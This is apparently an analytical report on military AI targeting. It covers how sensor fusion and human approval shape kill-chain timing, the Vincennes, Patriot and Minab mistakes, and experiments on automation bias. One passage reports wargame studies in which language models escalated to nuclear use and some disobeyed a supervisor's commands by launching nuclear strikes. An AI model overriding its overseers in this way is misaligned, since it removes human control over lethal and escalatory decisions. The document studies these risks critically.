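The cycle starts when a sensor records something. On a platform without onboard fusion, the data travel over the radio link to a headquarters. When an analyst is free, they compare the data with other reports to work out what the object is, and someone with the necessary authority decides whether to attack. The decision goes back to the platform, which acts on it, and someone checks the result.

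Onboard fusion shortens the first transmission because a platform that has already identified an object can send a label, a position and one picture instead of continuous video. A minute of video at 4 megabits per second is 240 megabits, while a 300-kilobyte picture is 2.4 megabits. Over a partly jammed link that carries 0.1 megabits per second, the video takes 40 minutes and the picture takes 24 seconds.

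Fusion also removes much of the work of combining reports by hand. The best public evidence comes from the Maven Smart System, American targeting software from Palantir that runs at headquarters, not on the platforms. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Staff previously worked with eight or nine systems and moved detections between them manually. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that gathering data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysis.

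Software can also shorten the wait for an analyst by selecting what people look at. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. But people may never look at anything the software fails to flag.

Even with sensor fusion, a platform must wait for human approval unless a military force authorizes it to act without approval. Better sensors do not make that authorization necessary.

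### An illustrative time budget

The times below are illustrative rather than measured. They are for an attack drone that has a good radio link and finds a vehicle about 2 kilometres away.

| Stage | Reports combined by hand (s) | Onboard fusion, person approves (s) | Machine-run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the object | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sending data | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Waiting for an analyst | 210 | 0 | 0 |
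| Combining reports and identifying the object | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for the approver | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Review and decision | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sending the command | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Flying to the target | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checking the result | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **720** | **196** | **96** |

When people combine the reports by hand, that is the slowest stage, and the 90-second approval takes up an eighth of the cycle. With onboard fusion, approval still takes 90 seconds but makes up 46 percent of the cycle, only because other stages have become faster. The slowest stage is now the flight, which faster computing cannot shorten, though approval's larger share makes the approver look like the bottleneck.

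Fusion saves 524 seconds in this example, and removing human approval saves another 100. About 84 percent of the total saving is therefore possible while a person still approves every attack. Reviewers should ask for the two savings separately, because people proposing a system may credit both to autonomy.

The time from sensing to impact, excluding the final check, falls from 690 seconds to 166 with fusion, and to 66 if the person is also removed. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second could travel 10.4, 2.5 or 1 kilometres in those times. Fusion also provides much of the benefit of fresher information.

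### One supervisor and ten platforms

The time budget follows a single attack. A person who supervises several platforms may receive a new request before finishing the last one. Suppose ten platforms each ask for a decision every four minutes, and each review takes 30 seconds. The workload is

load = n·s / T = 10 × 0.5 / 4 = 1.25

where n is the number of platforms, s the review time in minutes and T the number of minutes between one platform's requests. The supervisor faces 1.25 minutes of work every minute. Requests arrive at 2.5 a minute and the supervisor clears 2, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. After an hour, a new request waits 15 minutes for its review, which is longer than the entire 12-minute cycle in which people combined the reports by hand.

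With one supervisor, the queue keeps growing unless the average review takes less than 24 seconds, requests fall below two a minute, or the machine acts unapproved. Even then there can be long waits, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random times and every review takes equally long, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in the long run:

wait = load × s / [2 × (1 − load)]

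| Review time (s) | Minutes of work per minute | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.25 | Keeps growing |
| 24 | 1.00 | Keeps growing |
| 23 | 0.96 | 4.4 minutes |
| 20 | 0.83 | 50 seconds |
| 15 | 0.63 | 13 seconds |

A supervisor who takes 23 seconds per review keeps up on average, but the typical request still waits more than four minutes. Faster reviews would shorten the queue, but it is unclear whether anyone can judge an attack in 15 seconds. If two supervisors each handled five platforms, the average wait would fall to 25 seconds with full 30-second reviews.

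Better identification can also reduce the load. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the number of alarms fell from 68 to about 20 when two sensors with independent errors had to agree. The same proportional reduction here would lower the load from 1.25 to 0.38 without shortening any review, but the system would miss slightly more military vehicles.

Overloading a supervisor only delays attacks if a person is in the loop, meaning that each attack needs human approval. But if the person is on the loop, attacks proceed unless the supervisor stops them, so one who can review only 120 of 150 requests an hour lets the other 30 go ahead without review.

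### Measured and claimed time savings

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which teams of developers built planning software and the Air Force compared it with human staff. In the second experiment, DASH-2, the task was to plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software therefore produced plans at about 400 times the rate of the staff. He added that not all the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

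The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable and reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". It also reports that 70 percent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained errors.

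Faster planning can leave people with more to check. If checking a plan takes two minutes, ten machine plans take about 20 minutes to produce and check, longer than the staff needed to write three. A commander who checks only three would finish in about six minutes, but would need a sound way to choose them. Two of the developers in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for roughly 20 problems. One person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 solutions, even at 30 seconds each.

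The Air Force reported better results from DASH-3, a simulated battle with Canadian and British participants. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tools produced viable plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people. That comparison is between the best of the tools from seven teams and typical human performance. The Air Force also both ran the experiment and judged the plans. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers added its effects by hand. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of error Major General Claude described.

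Claims from the 2026 war in Iran are larger and harder to check. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems. "Hours or days" is also too imprecise to calculate how much time the tools save.

Strike counts are firmer evidence of pace. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. However, CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that after the tenth day, the pace settled at 300–500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original target list had probably run out. Staff then had to identify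 and validate each new target. If people had prepared much of the original list before the war, the first day's rate reflects that preparation as well as the software.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. CSIS quotes an assessment that the smaller team matched the larger one's performance, but gives no figure for wrongly chosen targets.

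Accuracy figures from the war are missing. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon disclosed how much its staff used Maven during strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, but declined to give specific examples of what the software did. Heavy use shows that staff found the software useful, not that it was accurate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on the first day also hit a school in Minab, killing more than 170 people. Breaking Defense says the reported cause was out-of-date intelligence. That doesn't establish what part the software played, if any, but processing out-of-date intelligence faster does not correct it.

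Better measurement would require setting goals in advance. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in its April 2025 report *Defense Command and Control* that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress in its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders.

### Whether speed is necessary

The case for letting machines decide is strongest in missile defence. By the standard radar-horizon formula, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second arrives 92 seconds later, and one travelling at 900 metres per second arrives after 31 seconds. If launching an interceptor and reaching the missile takes 15 seconds, the faster missile leaves 16 seconds for everything else, about half of what a 30-second review would need.

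Drones are slower but can create the same problem by arriving together. Twenty drones flying at 50 metres per second cover the last 5 kilometres in 100 seconds, but a person reviewing them one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would need ten minutes. Without automatic firing, most of the drones would get through. A person can still decide beforehand when to switch on the defence and which area and kinds of object it covers, and can switch it off afterwards.

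This argument applies to incoming weapons because their speed limits the time available for a decision. The needs of missile defence do not justify removing human approval from attacks on parked vehicles or buildings, which impose no such limit. Supporters of wider autonomy answer that an enemy with a faster decision cycle will move or fire first. Revised US targeting doctrine warns that future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The claim about adversaries is a forecast, which is much harder to test than a missile's flight time.

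Cyber defence raises the same issue. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise, set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to launch waves of cyberattacks that adapted to the defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. The exercise assumed the speed of the attacks, so participants could use it to explore responses but not to judge how likely such attacks are.

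The main reply to the argument from necessity is that a force can use the time it saves on sensing for longer human deliberation. In the illustrative budget, fusion saves 524 seconds. Giving half of that to the approver would extend approval from 90 seconds to almost six minutes, and the whole cycle would still be more than four minutes shorter than when people combined the reports by hand.

Longer recognition ranges can help in the same way. CSIS reports that the recognition software on Ukrainian drones can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away in ideal conditions. A drone flying at an assumed 25 metres per second would cover that distance in 80 seconds. It would take 40 seconds from 1 kilometre, the typical range in combat, and 12 seconds from 300 metres, the range of earlier versions. There is time for a 30-second human review from 1 kilometre but not from 300 metres, so better sensors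 can make human approval practical where it was not before.

Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH-3, said AI could free time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope that software will check planned targets against public sources such as Google Maps and that a person will review any anomaly. Such a check would add a few seconds to the decision cycle and could reveal that a building on an old target list is now a school.

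Commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and the pace of the first days in Iran suggests this option is attractive. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine, forces may give up human consideration for speed. Defense One (2026) describes the reliance on systems such as Maven as a choice of tactics over strategy, without a clear link between the targets and the aims of the war. If that criticism is right, striking faster would not help achieve those aims. A reviewer can find out how a force uses the time it saves by comparing the average time people spend on each target before and after the force adopts the software.

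### How two automated forces could escalate

Suppose two states patrol a disputed border with armed drones, and software on both sides can return fire without human approval. Jamming and wind carry one of state A's drones across the line, and state B's software classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down. A's software detects the shot and strikes the launcher, and B's software then strikes the base that launched A's strike. If each response takes 96 seconds, as in the machine-run cycle, A's leaders may only just be hearing about the lost drone after 15 minutes, when the two sides have already responded nine times, compared with once in a 12-minute cycle.

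Even rare errors can start such an exchange. If the software mistakes one harmless encounter in 1,000 for an attack, and the two forces have 1,000 encounters a day, the chance of at least one such error in a day is about 63 percent, assuming errors are independent. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" in describing these concerns. The escalation is inadvertent if each side intends its own response but not the war that follows.

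The published evidence for this comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in their game. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They call their report exploratory and recommend more games. The report describes one way a crisis could develop, but a single game is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

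*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on how people respond after an automated weapon makes a mistake. In the experiment, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, worked through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams had to plan a response.

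The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither accuracy nor training significantly affected the teams' choices, but China's behaviour after the misfire did. The experiment had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little reason to assume that leaders will restrict a weapon more tightly because its stated accuracy is low. The players had time to discuss their response, so the game does not test escalation at machine speed.

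Most recent studies replace the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three of these models. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Deadlines changed the behaviour of one model, GPT-5.2. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest choices rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline.

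Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. These accidents caused two of the three cases in which a player reached 1,000, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other. The accidents resemble a weapon that misfires in a crisis, but the models were playing national leaders. Their deadlines were measured in turns, not seconds, and each was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

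Other researchers suspect that the design of such games produces much of the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a crisis in which two AI-played states kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and also let players propose any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

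Instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of an earlier wargame with one small model. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Escalation still rose over the simulated 14 days, and the researchers did not measure whether less escalatory play achieved the states' goals. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

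These experiments are most relevant to leaders who ask a language model for advice in a crisis. They provide little evidence about software that classifies radar returns and fires interceptors. RAND's single game remains the most direct evidence on the effects of weapon speed.

Speed may matter less than it seems, at least for nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate can wait for better information. The same confidence may not restrain states in a border clash, where neither side expects to use nuclear weapons and a side that waits could lose a base.

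A force can limit the danger by treating defence and retaliation differently. In the border example, B's software could shoot down the stray drone automatically, while A's software would need a person's approval before striking the launcher. The exchange would pause after one shot, giving A's leaders time to learn that their drone had crossed the border. But in a real attack, the same rule would give B's launcher several more minutes to fire.

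## Whether people can review decisions in time

A rule that a person must approve each attack prevents a mistake only if that person can find the mistake and stop the attack. The approver needs enough time to examine the evidence as well as the machine's conclusion. Some of the evidence must be independent of that conclusion, because someone who sees only the label "military truck" can do little except agree with it. The approver must also know when the machine tends to be wrong. Finally, a refusal must stop the attack, and superiors must not punish the approver for a reasonable refusal.

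Time gets the most attention because it is the easiest of these factors to measure. But in the best-documented mistakes, the people involved lacked more than time, so extra time alone might not have saved anyone.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, reported in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Two of his superiors added comments and disagreed about what mattered most.

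The ship detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before Captain Rogers decided to fire. He learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision. He was fighting Iranian gunboats for most of that time, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

The ship's Aegis combat system measured the airliner's altitude correctly. Consoles in the operations room showed a steady climb, and the airliner was above 13,000 feet (about 4,000 metres) when the captain gave the order. But the four large screens he and his senior officers mainly relied on could not show altitude in real time, so they had to check a separate readout on a console.

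The aircraft's identity was less clear. Armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that equipment on an aircraft answers automatically with a code. Flight 655 was sending a civilian code, but military aircraft could send that code too. An operator also received a single reply with a code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. That reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. If this explanation is right, the equipment received a genuine signal and the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

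The crewman tracking the aircraft then repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested he had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure a fighter was attacking, he perceived the data as fitting an attack. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's conclusion that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

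The captain's main adviser on air threats passed these reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them". Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they reached that view independently. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

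The decision came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The aircraft was closing at 5 or 6 miles a minute, so it covered roughly 2 to 3 miles in that time. A person could have read a number on a console in those seconds, but could not have resolved every doubt.

It is less certain that a correct reading would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship, did not answer warnings and could still have attacked from that height. Crowe was defending an officer whose decision he considered reasonable, but his argument is still a reason not to blame the whole disaster on one misread number.

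Rogers had the power to refuse to fire, and he used it when his adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles. He held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to support the threat report. At nine miles he judged that he could no longer wait. Refusing was also obviously risky. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the revised rules told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

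Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weaker source than the inquiry, states that another American ship, the USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. If it is right, a crew with its own sensors and without the same preconceptions reached the correct answer, but too late to help Rogers.

In this case, Aegis supplied measurements, and the crew misread them or did not look at them. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. The inquiry doesn't support citing the case as an example of people wrongly overruling a machine, as is sometimes done. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), for example, write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

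### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Tornado case, by contrast, the software itself reached the wrong conclusion. On 22 March 2003 an American battery of Patriot air-defence missiles in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its two crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the Patriot crew. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

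The software classified missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land also met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, this seemed to confirm that it was a hostile missile, but it added very little evidence because the software had already counted the lack of a reply when it chose that label.

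Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace and could have given the crew better evidence. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

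The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general types of threat and gave little attention to false alarms. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But waiting could have killed them if the symbol was correct. The crew had a minute to decide, twice the 30 seconds allowed for a review in the earlier time budget, but they had hardly any independent evidence to review.

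*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board listed eight contributory factors, of which the IFF fault was only one. The two findings are compatible, since a crew can correctly follow poor procedures.

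On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute that year's Patriot accidents to failures in automated tracking and IFF, and to an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Their brief summary does not describe what the crew that fired on the F/A-18 saw or how long they had to decide, so the Tornado inquiry is the better guide to how a crew comes to approve a mistaken attack.

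The Vincennes and Tornado inquiries, and the commanders who reviewed them, proposed different changes for different kinds of failure.

| Source of the failure | What went wrong | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | The Tornado's IFF failed without warning its crew | Check every aircraft's IFF reply after take-off; make every fault trigger a cockpit warning |
| Classification software | Criteria for a missile also fitted a descending aircraft | Base the criteria on the known threat |
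| Display | The Vincennes's large screens did not show live altitude | Show on them whether an aircraft is climbing or descending |
| Training and organisation | The Patriot crew had learned to trust the system; on the Vincennes, an inexperienced officer held a post that should have provided a double check | Strengthen that post; coordinate airspace planning more closely with operations; study how crews perform under stress |
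| Human judgement | Officers on the Vincennes passed on a false report of a descent | Require a senior officer to confirm important reports |

A better display might have helped the Vincennes crew, but not the Patriot crew, whose screen accurately showed the software's conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. That testing would select calmer people but would not give them more evidence.

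### The school in Minab

In the strike on the Minab school, the time pressure came from the plan of attack, because the target could not move. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Klare reports more than 170.

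The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. In October 2026, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The published report could change parts of this account.

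According to these officials, an American intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people approving targets would not see evidence that could have stopped the attack.

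The outdated record went into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare and assess such lists, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes.

The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was current. Researchers call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and distinguish it from an error of commission, in which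 people follow a wrong recommendation.

Officials' accounts of the Minab school strike describe a human review in which people misunderstood what their software checked. The evidence does not show that an autonomous weapon failed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, and Central Command's head says that people kept the final authority over targets. The public accounts also don't establish whether an algorithm or a person put the school on the target list.

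The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm were another check, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams looked at the site before the strike. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have exposed the mistake. United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, that there were reasonable grounds to believe it had committed a war crime.

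Checking the database entry against a recent image would have delayed the strike on this one target, and the images had shown a school there for about eight years.

### Experiments with decision aids

Investigating an accident can show how a review failed, but not how often reviews fail, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that went well. Experiments can measure the failure rate, though under less realistic conditions.

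Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task in 2022, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

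Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may trust it before learning its limits. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

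The experiment mainly measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes, and a decision aid is supposed to get people to change wrong answers. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5, so many people may have followed the advice because they could hardly do the task themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on an AI than of who relies on it too much.

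Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were aged 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 percent.

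Those percentages understate the problem because they appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets gave up a correct answer because of the advice 8.3 percent of the time, and members of the public 18.2 percent of the time.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets' result rests on only 20 mistakes. The members of the public came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Nobody was tired or under fire, and cadets are not experienced officers. The study is still useful evidence against assuming that soldiers will accept whatever a machine tells them.

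### Distrust and loss of attention

People can also trust a machine too little. The tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable is usually called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias.

That figure is doubtful. The paper says it counts only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 the paper reports. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment does not give a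 reliable rate of aversion, although it does suggest that many people are slow to change a first answer.

Operators can reasonably learn to distrust a detector that often raises false alarms. In the earlier spoofing example, only one alarm in six was genuine. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right five times out of six, but would miss every attack. Telling operators to trust the detector more would not help unless engineers first reduced its false alarms.

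A very reliable machine creates the opposite difficulty, because people lose the habit of looking for its mistakes. If its recommendations are wrong once in 1,000 times and an approver reviews one every 30 seconds, mistakes will be more than eight hours apart on average. People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

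Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This effect can reduce the benefit of better software. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 percent of its recommendations and the approver accepts 18 percent of the wrong ones. Accepted mistakes then make up 1.8 percent of all recommendations. If an improved version is wrong 5 percent of the time, but the approver checks less carefully and accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, accepted mistakes rise to 2 percent.

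The aircraft experiments could not detect this effect, because the advice was right about as often as it was wrong. They also could not measure errors of omission like the one reported at Minab, because participants always examined the aircraft and answered before any advice appeared, so they never waited for a machine to alert them. This order probably also protected them from some errors of commission. The Patriot crew, by contrast, saw the missile symbol before they judged the track. The rates from these experiments may therefore be too low for real operations.

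### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy to build is a display of how uncertain the machine is. The closest thing to a test of it is the description of each adviser in the aircraft experiments. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they believed the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. In the comparison group of young adults, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables give higher overall rates than its text, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

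Cadets evidently pay attention to information about reliability, but the researchers had set the advisers described as extensively tested to be wrong just as often as the others. Displaying a system's uncertainty likewise helps only if the number is right, and classifiers are often overconfident in new conditions. The experiments also described only the reliability of the adviser as a whole. They did not test a separate uncertainty for each recommendation, which an approver would need in order to know which ones to check.

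Requiring approvers to write down a reason could make them look at the evidence, or they could just copy the same sentence every time. Neither of these experiments tested this. The nearest evidence is a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite as finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful rule would therefore require approvers to enter a fact they have to look up. If the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes had been asked for the altitude on his own console, he could have found it in seconds, and it would have contradicted the report he was passing on. When the target is a building, the approver could enter the date of the latest image they had examined.

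Forces could also have approvers record their own identification before they see the machine's label, as the experiments did. This would give an independent judgement, but it takes time, and these studies did not compare it with showing the label first. It also works only if the approver can identify the object without help, which the average participant in the nine-country survey could barely do.

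How much a second approver helps depends on how independently the two people judge. If each person accepts 18 percent of wrong recommendations and their judgments are independent, both will accept only about 3 percent. If the second person accepts half of the mistakes that the first has accepted, the figure is 9 percent. If the second simply trusts the first, it stays at 18. Several people on the Vincennes could have corrected the report of a descent, but they mostly relied on one another. A second approver should therefore use different evidence and not see the first person's answer. Even then, the force needs twice as much reviewing time, which may be impossible when one supervisor is already falling behind. Requiring both people to approve will also block more justified attacks. None of the experiments here measured how well such pairs perform under pressure.

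Training has slightly better support from the West Point results, but its effect depends on what it teaches. Patriot crews were fully trained, and their training had taught them to trust the system. Practice with false alarms would address that trust, particularly if instructors mix a few wrong recommendations into a long series of correct ones, so that trainees also learn what it is like to look for rare errors.

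Software can also check for mistakes. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These had already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work cited in a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Nobody can judge how much protection the functions provide without knowing how many errors they missed. There is also a risk that staff will again treat the absence of a flag as proof that the intelligence is sound, and they would now have more reason to do so.

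None of these measures helps an approver who cannot refuse. Participants in the experiments could reject advice without consequences, so the experiments did not test how an officer would act when a commander wants 1,000 targets hit in a day. Records of past decisions are more informative. If a machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, 1,000 recommendations will contain about 20 mistakes, and approvers who accept every recommendation will catch none of them. A reviewer should ask how many recommendations people refused, what evidence they used, and what happened afterwards to those who refused.

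## Keeping limits in force after the radio link is lost

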